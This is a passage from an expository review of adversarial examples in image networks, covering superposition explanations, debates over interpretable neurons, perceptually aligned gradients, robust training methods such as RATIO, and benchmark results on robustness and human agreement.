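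$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Suppose a faint texture in the fur averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, but an invisible change to the image can move it by 0.5 either way. The texture is useful but not robust, because the worst change lowers its average agreement with the label from 0.1 to −0.4. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network may well learn to use the texture.

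To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues made adversarial examples, such as a picture of a dog altered so that a trained network labelled it "cat". They then gave each altered photograph its wrong label and trained a new network on the results. This network had only seen pictures that people would call mislabelled, yet it classified ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance.

The network could not have learned the right answers from the visible content of the pictures, so it must have learned them from the invisible changes. This is strong evidence that at least some adversarial changes contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs. This result does not explain why the network represents those patterns in a way that a tiny change can disturb.

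### Storing more features than dimensions

Researchers who study the inside of networks use "feature" for something the network represents, such as pointed ears. They usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of a layer's activations. In this picture, which Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, also use, the activations $h$ are a sum of directions $v_i$, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of its feature. If every direction has length 1, the next layer can read feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$:

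$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's true strength. The sum is interference from other features, each contributing in proportion to its overlap $v_j \cdot v_i$ with feature $j$. Perpendicular directions have no overlap, but a layer with 20 units has room for only 20 of them. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has units, so some of their directions must overlap.

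Imagine a layer with two units that stores three features (pointed ears, a long muzzle and greenery) along directions 120 degrees apart. Each pair then has an overlap of −0.5. If the next layer replaces negative readings with zero, it gets these results:

| Features present, each with strength 1 | Reading for ears | Reading for muzzle | Reading for greenery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 1 | 0 | 0 |
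| Ears and muzzle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one of the three features is present, but they are useless when all three are. Superposition therefore works best for sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. Most photographs contain neither an accordion nor a fire engine, so a network can let those two features overlap with few errors.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. In symbols, it turns the activations $h$ into feature strengths $a$, and those into a reconstruction $\hat h$:

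$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one learned feature. As Cirillo and colleagues set out, training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|a\|_1.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the balance between accurate reconstruction and low total activity. In the two-unit example, an autoencoder with three features could find the three original directions if most of its training inputs contained only one feature. Another version, TopK, drops the activity penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each input.

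### How interference can help an attacker

Suppose that 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and that an attacker raises each of them by 0.05. Each one adds only 0.005 to the target's reading, but together they add

$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5.$$

If the 100 changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically move the reading by about 0.05. A network can filter out interference of that size by subtracting a constant, say 0.2, and treating anything below zero as absent. The coordinated attack would still produce a reading of 0.3 after the subtraction. If the features didn't overlap, an attacker limited to changing each one by 0.05 could raise the target by only 0.05.

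Gorton and Lewis add that the attacker can repeat this at every layer, because false readings in one layer become inputs to the next. They also think superposition explains why adversarial changes look like noise, because the attack combines many features that are unrelated to the target but whose directions overlap with it. Superposition might also explain why adversarial training tends to lower accuracy, if a network has to store fewer features to become robust.

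The sum works as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, where thousands of tiny pixel changes add up. Superposition adds a reason why the network is sensitive to those particular combinations of changes.

This account has more trouble explaining Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. If the attacks worked only through unrelated features, a new network trained on the altered pictures would learn to associate those features with "cat", which would not help it recognise real cats. But an attack can also change the target feature directly. Suppose that all the features are equally easy to change and that the limit applies to the sum of the squared changes. The best attack then changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target, so it changes the target ten times as much as each of the 100 overlapping features. The target accounts for half of the sum, since $1^2 = 100 \times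 0.1^2$. The altered pictures would then contain faint but genuine evidence for "cat" as well as interference, so both explanations could be true of the same attack.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy models adapted from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and co-workers. Each model receives 100 numbers, compresses them into 20 units and tries to reconstruct the originals:

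$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Every input number is a feature, so the researchers know exactly which features the model has to store, which nobody knows for a real network. Each stored feature has a column in $W$ of length about 1, so the sum of the squared weights is roughly the number of stored features. Dividing that sum by the model's 20 dimensions gives the number of features per dimension. A value above 1 means that the model is using superposition.

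They trained 30 models, varying how often each feature appeared in the data from 10% to 100% of the time. The models generally stored more features per dimension when the features were rarer. The attack changed each input by up to 10% of the average input's length, in a direction chosen to increase the reconstruction error. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

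This experiment changed superposition by changing the data, and rarer features might also affect vulnerability in other ways. Gorton and Lewis reply that fewer active features should make a model more robust, so the experiment probably understates the effect of superposition.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, training new models on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. At the same feature frequency, these models were less vulnerable than ordinary models and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they compared in detail, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference on average. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so how the features overlap seems to matter as well as how many there are.

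This part of the evidence depends on how one counts features. If adversarial training only shortened the columns of $W$, the feature count and the interference would both fall, even though the model still stored the same features in superposition at the same angles.

To study a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. They could not count the features in these networks or adjust superposition directly, so they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy for superposition. With the same number of active autoencoder features (8, 16 or 32), the error was lower for the more robust networks.

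Gorton and Lewis reason that activations are harder for an autoencoder to reconstruct when more features overlap, and they could think of no other change that would lower the error. A robust network's activations might also vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the network stored just as many features per direction. Low error is also weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a network computes with, since autoencoders can find apparently meaningful features in networks with random weights.

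They also predicted that, if attacks exploit interference, attacked pictures would activate more autoencoder features. In the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary pictures activated 126 features on average, while pictures altered by a many-step attack activated 351. A single-step attack raised the average only to 128. The increase under the many-step attack fits the prediction, but an autoencoder may need more features to reconstruct any activations unlike those in its training data, regardless of why the attack works.

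### Sufficient but not necessary

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues at Imperial College London studied the mechanism in more detail in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (ICML 2026). They began with an artificial task in which each class has one or more numbers that count as evidence for it, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. This rule gives the correct answer after any change to the input, so nobody has to judge whether an altered example still belongs to its original class.

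The network is linear and has to pass information about $k$ classes through a narrow layer of $m$ units, with $m$ smaller than $k$. Let $W_e$ be the weights leading into that layer, and let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be the directions from which the network reads the scores of the correct class and the attacker's target class. Stevinson and colleagues proved that the most effective change of a given total size is

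$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s).$$

In the trained networks, the formula means that if a third class overlaps the target by 0.3 and the correct class by −0.2, the attack raises the evidence for that third class in proportion to the difference, 0.5. This change follows from the angles inside the network, although it looks arbitrary to someone who sees only the input.

The attacks that projected gradient descent found matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score 0. Some agreement is expected, because projected gradient descent follows the gradient, and in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the margin between the two classes.

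A better test is to remove the compression. When the narrow layer had as many units as there were classes, the network gave each class a direction perpendicular to the others, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Adding classes without widening the layer steadily lowered accuracy under attack. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

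These results show that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary, and Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is. In the artificial task, a network with enough units can learn the exact rule that defines the right answer, which leaves an attacker nothing to exploit. No such simple rule separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, so an image classifier can be vulnerable for other reasons, and an attack will exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

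The artificial task also suggests why attacks on one network often fool another. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to appear together in a fixed cyclical pattern, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred. On this account, networks trained on similar photographs share weaknesses because they learn similar arrangements from them.

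Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, a common design for image networks, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict an attack's side effects on classes other than the correct one and the target. One attack that turned a truck into a "car", for example, also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". These are the results for small colour photographs in ten classes:

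| Units in the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

The prediction is very good with two units and poor with ten. The high correlation with two units may be partly automatic, because so small a layer leaves few possible directions for an attack. The correlation measures which other classes an attack affects, not how easily the attack succeeds. It is good evidence that attacks follow the overlaps in tightly compressed networks, but it leaves most of the pattern unexplained in the most accurate network in the table.

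A network without a narrow layer can also compress its features and crowd its classes together. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, in networks whose final features had 384 dimensions. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in those features fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Evidence that single neurons make sense

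Much of the early support for superposition came from polysemantic neurons, which seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Anthropic (2023) cited it as a reason to look for better units than neurons. In 2026, several groups reported that neurons are much easier to understand than this example suggests.

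*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to establish the earlier view, made a much broader argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for Inception v1. With an improved design but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones.

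Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles" and estimates that about 90% of these poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job, and Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

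In a November study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output, as well as what activates it. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, gives the example of a neuron that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

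### What this means for the superposition account

If Cammarata is right about Inception v1, it can no longer be used as the standard example of superposition in a real image network. Its adversarial examples would then need another main explanation, such as the one Ilyas and colleagues gave. A useful test would be to attack the improved versions of the network. If their neurons are as clean as Cammarata reports and tiny changes to an image still easily cause errors, superposition among the neurons is probably not the main cause of adversarial examples.

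Shone and Dunlap's finding counts less against superposition because polysemantic neurons and superposition are different things. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, points out that neurons can respond to several features without superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons could store two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons would respond to both features, but the features would not interfere. Neurons that are hard to interpret therefore do not prove superposition, and finding that most neurons are interpretable does not rule it out.

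In a transformer, the neurons may be clear while the superposition is elsewhere. Every layer of a transformer adds its results to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, from which later layers read. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron adds one fixed vector to this stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers have 12 layers of 1,536 neurons, or 18,432 neurons in all, but the stream has only 384 dimensions. Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, the vectors could not all be perpendicular. (Some neurons may duplicate one another, which would reduce the number of distinct features.)

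Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that interference would remain even with a perfect list of features, because features have to communicate through the narrow residual stream. An attacker could exploit that interference even if researchers understood every neuron.

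Weak activations may matter more for attacks than for ordinary use. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations studied in a language model to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. It also reports that descriptions of neurons are most accurate for strong activations. Lewis co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one on adversarial examples. Their results are compatible because the loss measures the average effect of weak activations on ordinary text, where their interference may largely cancel out. In the example with 100 features, the attacker succeeds by making many weak activations push in the same direction. If attacks usually work this way, setting weak activations to zero should block many of them, at least until attackers adapt.

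The sparsity result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Both figures matter for superposition, because interference depends on how many features are active at once and how many dimensions they share.

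The neuron findings also cast doubt on the idea that overlaps are arbitrary. Cammarata argues that neurons group related things, and Stevinson and colleagues found that similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tend to have overlapping directions. Their mechanism still works if the overlaps are meaningful, since an attacker needs only the overlap. But Gorton and Lewis's explanation for why attacks look like noise depends on the overlapping features being unrelated, so it is less convincing if most overlaps reflect real similarities.

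This arithmetic assumes that features are directions whose effects add up. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found two vectors that each steered a language model towards a different task when added to its activations. Adding both steered it towards a third, unrelated task. A defender of superposition could reply that a search for such vectors may exploit interference, much as an adversarial attack does. Even so, the experiment shows that the combined effect of two changes can be very different from the sum of their separate effects, so the figure of 0.5 from 100 small nudges illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the effect in any real network.

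## Whether robust networks are easier to explain

Ilyas and colleagues' experiment suggests that ordinary networks rely partly on patterns people cannot see. A network that resists adversarial examples should rely more on visible patterns, which might also make its decisions easier to explain. Gradient maps of image networks seem to support this. An ordinary network's map usually looks like static, even if the network is accurate. After adversarial training, the map for a photograph of a dog often looks like a rough sketch of the dog.

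### Gradients that resemble the object

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) credits Tsipras and co-workers with the first report of this effect. Later researchers named it "perceptually aligned gradients" and also found it in networks made robust by averaging over random noise. A researcher can also use a robust classifier as a crude image generator by repeatedly changing a picture in the direction that raises one class's score. Conversely, training a network to have meaningful-looking gradients can make it more robust.

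The gradient is the exact derivative of the score in both standard and robust networks, so a gradient map that looks like a sketch of a dog is no more faithful than one that looks like static. Adversarial training changes the network that the map describes without making the map more accurate. This does not explain why a robust network responds most to changes that look meaningful to people.

### Changes along the manifold and away from it

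Srinivas and colleagues' explanation uses the data manifold, the region where realistic pictures lie. They argue that a gradient looks meaningful if it points along the manifold, which happens when the network is more robust to changes that leave the manifold than to changes along it.

In a simple example, pictures have only two pixels, which are equally bright in every realistic picture. If brightness is measured from the average, each realistic picture is $(t, t)$, with $t$ above 0 for cats and below 0 for dogs. The manifold is a diagonal line in a two-dimensional space. A linear network with weights $(w_1, w_2)$ gives a realistic picture a margin of $(w_1 + w_2)\,t$, which depends on the weights only through their sum. Networks with weights (5, −3) and (1, 1) therefore agree on every realistic picture, with a margin of $2t$.

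Their gradients, which in a linear network are the weights, are very different. The gradient (1, 1) points along the diagonal, towards a more typical cat. The gradient (5, −3) is the sum of (1, 1) and (4, −4), and (4, −4) points perpendicular to the diagonal, towards pictures with one bright pixel and one dark one. This off-manifold part accounts for 32/34, or 94%, of the gradient's squared length.

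The same calculation works for any network with a smooth score $f$. A small random change $u$ alters the score by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot u$. If $u$ is equally strong in every direction, the average squared effect is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If only the off-manifold part of $u$ acts, the effect is proportional to the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. As the changes shrink towards zero, therefore,

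$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u) - f(x))^2\big]} = \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

The left side measures how much of the network's sensitivity is to changes that leave the manifold, and the right side measures how much of its gradient points off the manifold. The theorem is correct, but the two sides describe nearly the same fact. The explanation also requires that robust training reduces off-manifold sensitivity in particular and that people find gradients along the manifold meaningful, and neither claim follows from the theorem.

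The first claim is surprising because the usual training methods treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues illustrate their answer with a method that penalises the squared length of the gradient:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2$$

A network has to respond to changes along the manifold to tell cats from dogs, so reducing the first penalty makes its answers worse. It doesn't need to respond to changes off the manifold, so training can reduce the second penalty without making the answers much worse. In the two-pixel example, the shortest weight vector whose entries add up to 2 is (1, 1). This argument is a proof for linear networks, but Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for deep networks.

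### Three regimes of robustness

They therefore tested deep networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They applied several kinds of robust training, each at a range of strengths. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, to estimate which directions lay along the manifold. To judge how meaningful a gradient looked, they compared it with the direction in which a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, would change the picture to make it more typical of its class.

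With little or no robust training, the networks were accurate but more sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it, and their gradients looked like noise. Srinivas and colleagues call this weak robustness. As they strengthened the training, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. The gradients most closely resembled the diffusion model's directions at an intermediate strength. Srinivas and colleagues call this regime Bayes-aligned, after the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible given perfect knowledge of how the data arise. With still stronger training, which led to what they call excessive robustness, the networks also stopped responding to realistic differences. Accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients no longer resembled the diffusion model's directions.

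The two-pixel example can illustrate all three regimes. The third network below has weights of (0.1, 0.1). The last two rows use a faint cat at (0.3, 0.3) and a clear cat at (1, 1).

| | Weak: (5, −3) | Bayes-aligned: (1, 1) | Excessive: (0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin change along the manifold, (+0.1, +0.1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Margin change off the manifold, (+0.1, −0.1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
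| Distance from the faint cat to a different decision | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Probability of "cat" for the clear cat | 88% | 88% | 55% |

(The excessively robust network still makes the right decisions here because the example has no difficult cases.)

Backgrounds are a harder case because a photograph stays realistic when a lawn becomes a carpet. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier ignores such changes if the background carries no information about the label. They tested whether real networks do the same by adding a letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained one. But if huskies usually appear on snow, the snow carries information about the label, and even a Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient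 may highlight it. A clear gradient map therefore doesn't guarantee that the network uses the features its designers intended.

The experiments also measured plausibility rather than faithfulness. A gradient scored well if it looked like the output of an image generator. That is a good test of the effect Srinivas and colleagues wanted to explain, but not of how much the gradient reveals about the network.

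Ignoring off-manifold changes makes out-of-distribution (OOD) detection harder. The network with weights (1, 1) gives the unrealistic picture (0.9, −0.3) a margin of 0.6, the same as the faint cat's. Making a network more robust can therefore leave it as confident about a picture unlike any in its training data as about a realistic one.

### RATIO

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, found this overconfidence in adversarially trained networks and tried to remove it. Their training method, RATIO, aims for robust decisions, low confidence on OOD pictures and meaningful counterfactual explanations all at once. In the notation used earlier for adversarial training and outlier exposure, it minimises

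$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon_i} \ell\big(f(x + \delta), y\big)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon_o} \ell\big(f(x' + \delta), u\big)\Big].$$

The first part is ordinary adversarial training on in-distribution images. The second part starts from an outlier $x'$, searches for the small change that moves the network's output furthest from equal probabilities $u$, and trains the network to keep its output close to $u$ despite that change. Outlier exposure uses the same second part without the search, so it protects only the outliers themselves, not nearby inputs.

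For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from a collection of 80 million small photographs. In the RATIO-0.25 version, training allowed changes of Euclidean length up to 0.25 for familiar pictures and 1 for outliers. The table gives the results in percent, with the maximum softmax probability as the detector. Robust accuracy is measured under changes of length up to 0.5. For worst-case AUROC, an attacker can change each OOD picture by up to 1 to raise the network's confidence.

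| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC | Worst-case AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 8.7 |
| Attacks on outliers only | 94.1 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 81.9 |
| Attacks on familiar pictures only | 94.0 | 65.0 | 92.7 | 42.0 |
| RATIO-0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 |

The ordinary network detects unaltered OOD pictures well, but almost any attack defeats it. Adversarial training on familiar pictures alone makes the decisions robust but leaves the worst-case AUROC below 50%. On OOD pictures, this network's average confidence in its top class was still 55%, compared with 62% for the ordinary network and 34% for RATIO-0.25. (The worst-case figures are upper limits, because a better attack might lower them.)

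The second part of the objective also raised robust accuracy on familiar pictures, from 65.0% to 70.5%. Augustin and colleagues suggest that keeping the network undecided around outliers teaches it to ignore spurious features everywhere, and that the extra pictures reduce overfitting. Training with attacks on outliers alone gave 52.3% robust accuracy (third row of the table), which supports their explanation, although that network was smaller than the others.

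RATIO was less successful on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Accuracy fell from 81.5% to 74.4%, and the worst-case AUROC reached only 54.5%. The method also needs examples of outliers, and its benefit may not extend to pictures very different from those examples, a weakness Li and colleagues also found in outlier exposure.

### Why a counterfactual image needs a robust network

Augustin and colleagues define a visual counterfactual for a target class $t$ as the picture within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original that the network most confidently assigns to that class:

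$$x^{(t)} = \arg\max_{\|z - x\|_2 \le \varepsilon} p_t(z)$$

Optimizing an image so that an ordinary network assigns it to a new class produces an adversarial example. In one illustration, the network quickly became almost certain of the new class, although the picture had gained only fine-grained noise.

The two-pixel example shows why. For the network with weights (5, −3), the picture on the decision boundary nearest to the faint cat is about (0.21, 0.35). It is useless as an explanation because it is off the manifold and looks almost the same as the cat. For the network with weights (1, 1), the same search finds (0, 0), the realistic picture halfway between cats and dogs, which is a useful explanation.

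In the pictures from robust CIFAR-10 networks, cats gained pointed ears, cars gained wheels and deer gained antlers, so the results were no longer adversarial examples.

One could instead search for counterfactuals with an image generator that produces only realistic pictures, but Augustin and colleagues wanted the meaningful changes to come from the classifier. A realistic counterfactual from a generator may reveal more about the generator than about the classifier, which might already have changed its answer in response to invisible noise.

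Ordinary adversarial training produced counterfactuals about as good as RATIO's when the search started from a familiar CIFAR-10 picture. RATIO did better on OOD pictures, where its confidence in a class usually rose only after features of that class had appeared. On two datasets, such features already appeared with changes of length 1, so Augustin and colleagues questioned whether to train networks to resist larger changes. If a change that small can make a cat look something like a dog, a network whose prediction stays the same is excessively robust in Srinivas and colleagues' sense.

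### Later attempts to combine the properties

Joint energy-based training gives a classifier a second task, modelling how common each picture is. It treats the logits as a joint probability of pictures and labels:

$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $E(x)$ is the energy that some OOD detectors use, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Ordinary training raises only the probability of the correct label given the picture. Joint training also lowers the energy of real pictures and raises the energy of pictures the network generates. The network generates these pictures by taking many small, noisy steps towards lower energy.

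In theory this should also help with OOD inputs, but the early results were poor. Augustin and colleagues tested a published network of this kind and measured an AUROC of 75.0% and a worst-case AUROC of 14.6%. The ordinary network's AUROC was 94.2%.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, added adversarial training to the method. They had found that an attack changed a picture's energy by 10.2 on average in an ordinary network, 5.9 in a joint energy-based one and 1.5 in an adversarially trained one. Their method searches for the small change that raises the energy most and trains the network to close the gap:

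$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde x \text{ near } x} \big(E(\tilde x \mid x) - E(x)\big)\Big]$$

The best version classified 90.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 66.1% under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255. Most of this robustness seems to come from standard adversarial training. When Jiang and colleagues removed both energy terms from another version, robust accuracy fell only from 64.6% to 63.0%, although training collapsed partway through and the generated pictures became much worse. They measured accuracy, robustness and picture quality, so their results do not show that the network was easier to explain.

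Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, put explanations directly into the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

The first term rewards correct labels. The second penalises any change an attack causes in the network's answer or its heat map, since small changes to an input can alter both. The third pushes the heat map towards a guide that marks the important parts of the picture, and the fourth encourages consistent results on blends of two pictures from the same class.

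In earlier work, people usually drew the guide by hand. Chen and colleagues avoid this work by using a greyscale copy of the photograph, arguing that it shows edges and contrast. But a greyscale copy is brighter where the photograph is brighter, so for a black cat on snow, it would direct the network's attention to the snow.

The method was far more accurate under attack than the seven other methods tested, on all eight collections of photographs. On one collection, it classified 55.7% of pictures correctly, compared with 7.3% for the next best method. But the seven did not include the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, so the gap may be due more to the use of attacks during training than to explanations.

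Comprehensiveness was better than with ordinary training on seven of the eight collections, which means that removing the highlighted region lowered the score more. Sufficiency was worse on seven of the eight, which means that the score fell further when the network saw only the highlighted region. On one collection, that drop grew from 15 to 52 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the maps sometimes highlight parts of the object, such as a cat's paws, that matter less to the classification.

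### How robust current networks are

Researchers usually compare robust image networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list has 98 networks, the latest from 2024, and the attacks can change each pixel by up to 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives selected entries from March 2026. These networks date from 2020 to 2023 and classify about 63–66% of pictures correctly under attack, which is below the record but well above the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 with a different set of attacks. Jiang and colleagues' 66.1% is in the same range.

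Attacks on ImageNet networks use smaller changes, of up to 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong networks, tested on 1,000 photographs. The best, a large transformer called Swin-L, was 79.7% accurate on ordinary photographs and 62.3% under attack. An older design, ResNet-101, scored 71.0% and 42.2%.

So even networks that researchers call robust fail on a third or more of the pictures in these tests. Robustness also has drawbacks besides lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) cites evidence that adversarial training widens the differences in accuracy between classes and makes it easier to find out whether a particular person's data was used in training. Someone who wants a robust network only for its clearer explanations needs to know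 how much those explanations add.

### Whether clearer maps reveal more

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) argues that gradient maps of robust networks contain more information about the decision boundary. "Normal" is meant in the geometric sense, perpendicular to that boundary.

In a linear network the gradient is always perpendicular to the one boundary. A deep network of the common kind is linear only within small regions, each with its own gradient. If the nearest part of the boundary lies in another region, the gradient at the picture may point the wrong way. (This is also why attacks with many small steps usually work better than those with one large step.) Wang and colleagues proved that if the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, and $x'$ is the nearest point on the boundary, then

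$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \lambda\, \|x' - x\|.$$

They argue that robust networks have smoother boundaries and so a smaller $\lambda$. Robustness also moves the boundary further away, which increases the second factor, so the inequality alone doesn't guarantee a better map. In their ImageNet measurements, the average gap between the two gradients was 8.5 for an ordinary network and between 0.4 and 2.3 for three robust ones. Some of this drop could come from robust networks having smaller gradients overall, since that would shrink the difference between any two gradients.

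Robust training may be unnecessary for clear maps if their clarity comes from boundary information. Wang and colleagues searched for the nearest adversarial example and used it as the baseline for integrated gradients, which gave sharper maps that fitted the objects better, even for ordinary networks. A map that outlines a dog is therefore poor evidence that the network is robust or that it relies on the dog's visible features. How well a map fits the object is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness, because an ordinary network may be using an invisible texture in the same place.

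A clear map may also encourage people to assume that the network categorizes things as they do. Reznik and colleagues tested that assumption on their four robust ImageNet networks. For each pair of networks, they used an image generator to make pictures that the two confidently assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes, with ten people judging each.

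The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 85–87% of the time, while each network's choice predicted it 49–51% of the time. The design fixes the networks' average at 50%, because the two networks being compared always disagree and a person's answer matches exactly one of them. The useful comparison is therefore between the networks, and none of the four did clearly better than the others.

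A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still unusual and deliberately difficult for robust networks, so these numbers do not apply to ordinary photographs. However, the results do show that a network can resist tiny changes and still place the boundary between two classes where most people would not.

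### Simpler features and larger circuits

Gradient maps relate inputs to outputs, but robustness might also simplify the computation between them. If robust networks have less superposition, their internal features should be easier to separate, and researchers might need fewer parts of the network to explain a given behaviour. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, September 2026) tested both ideas on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights.

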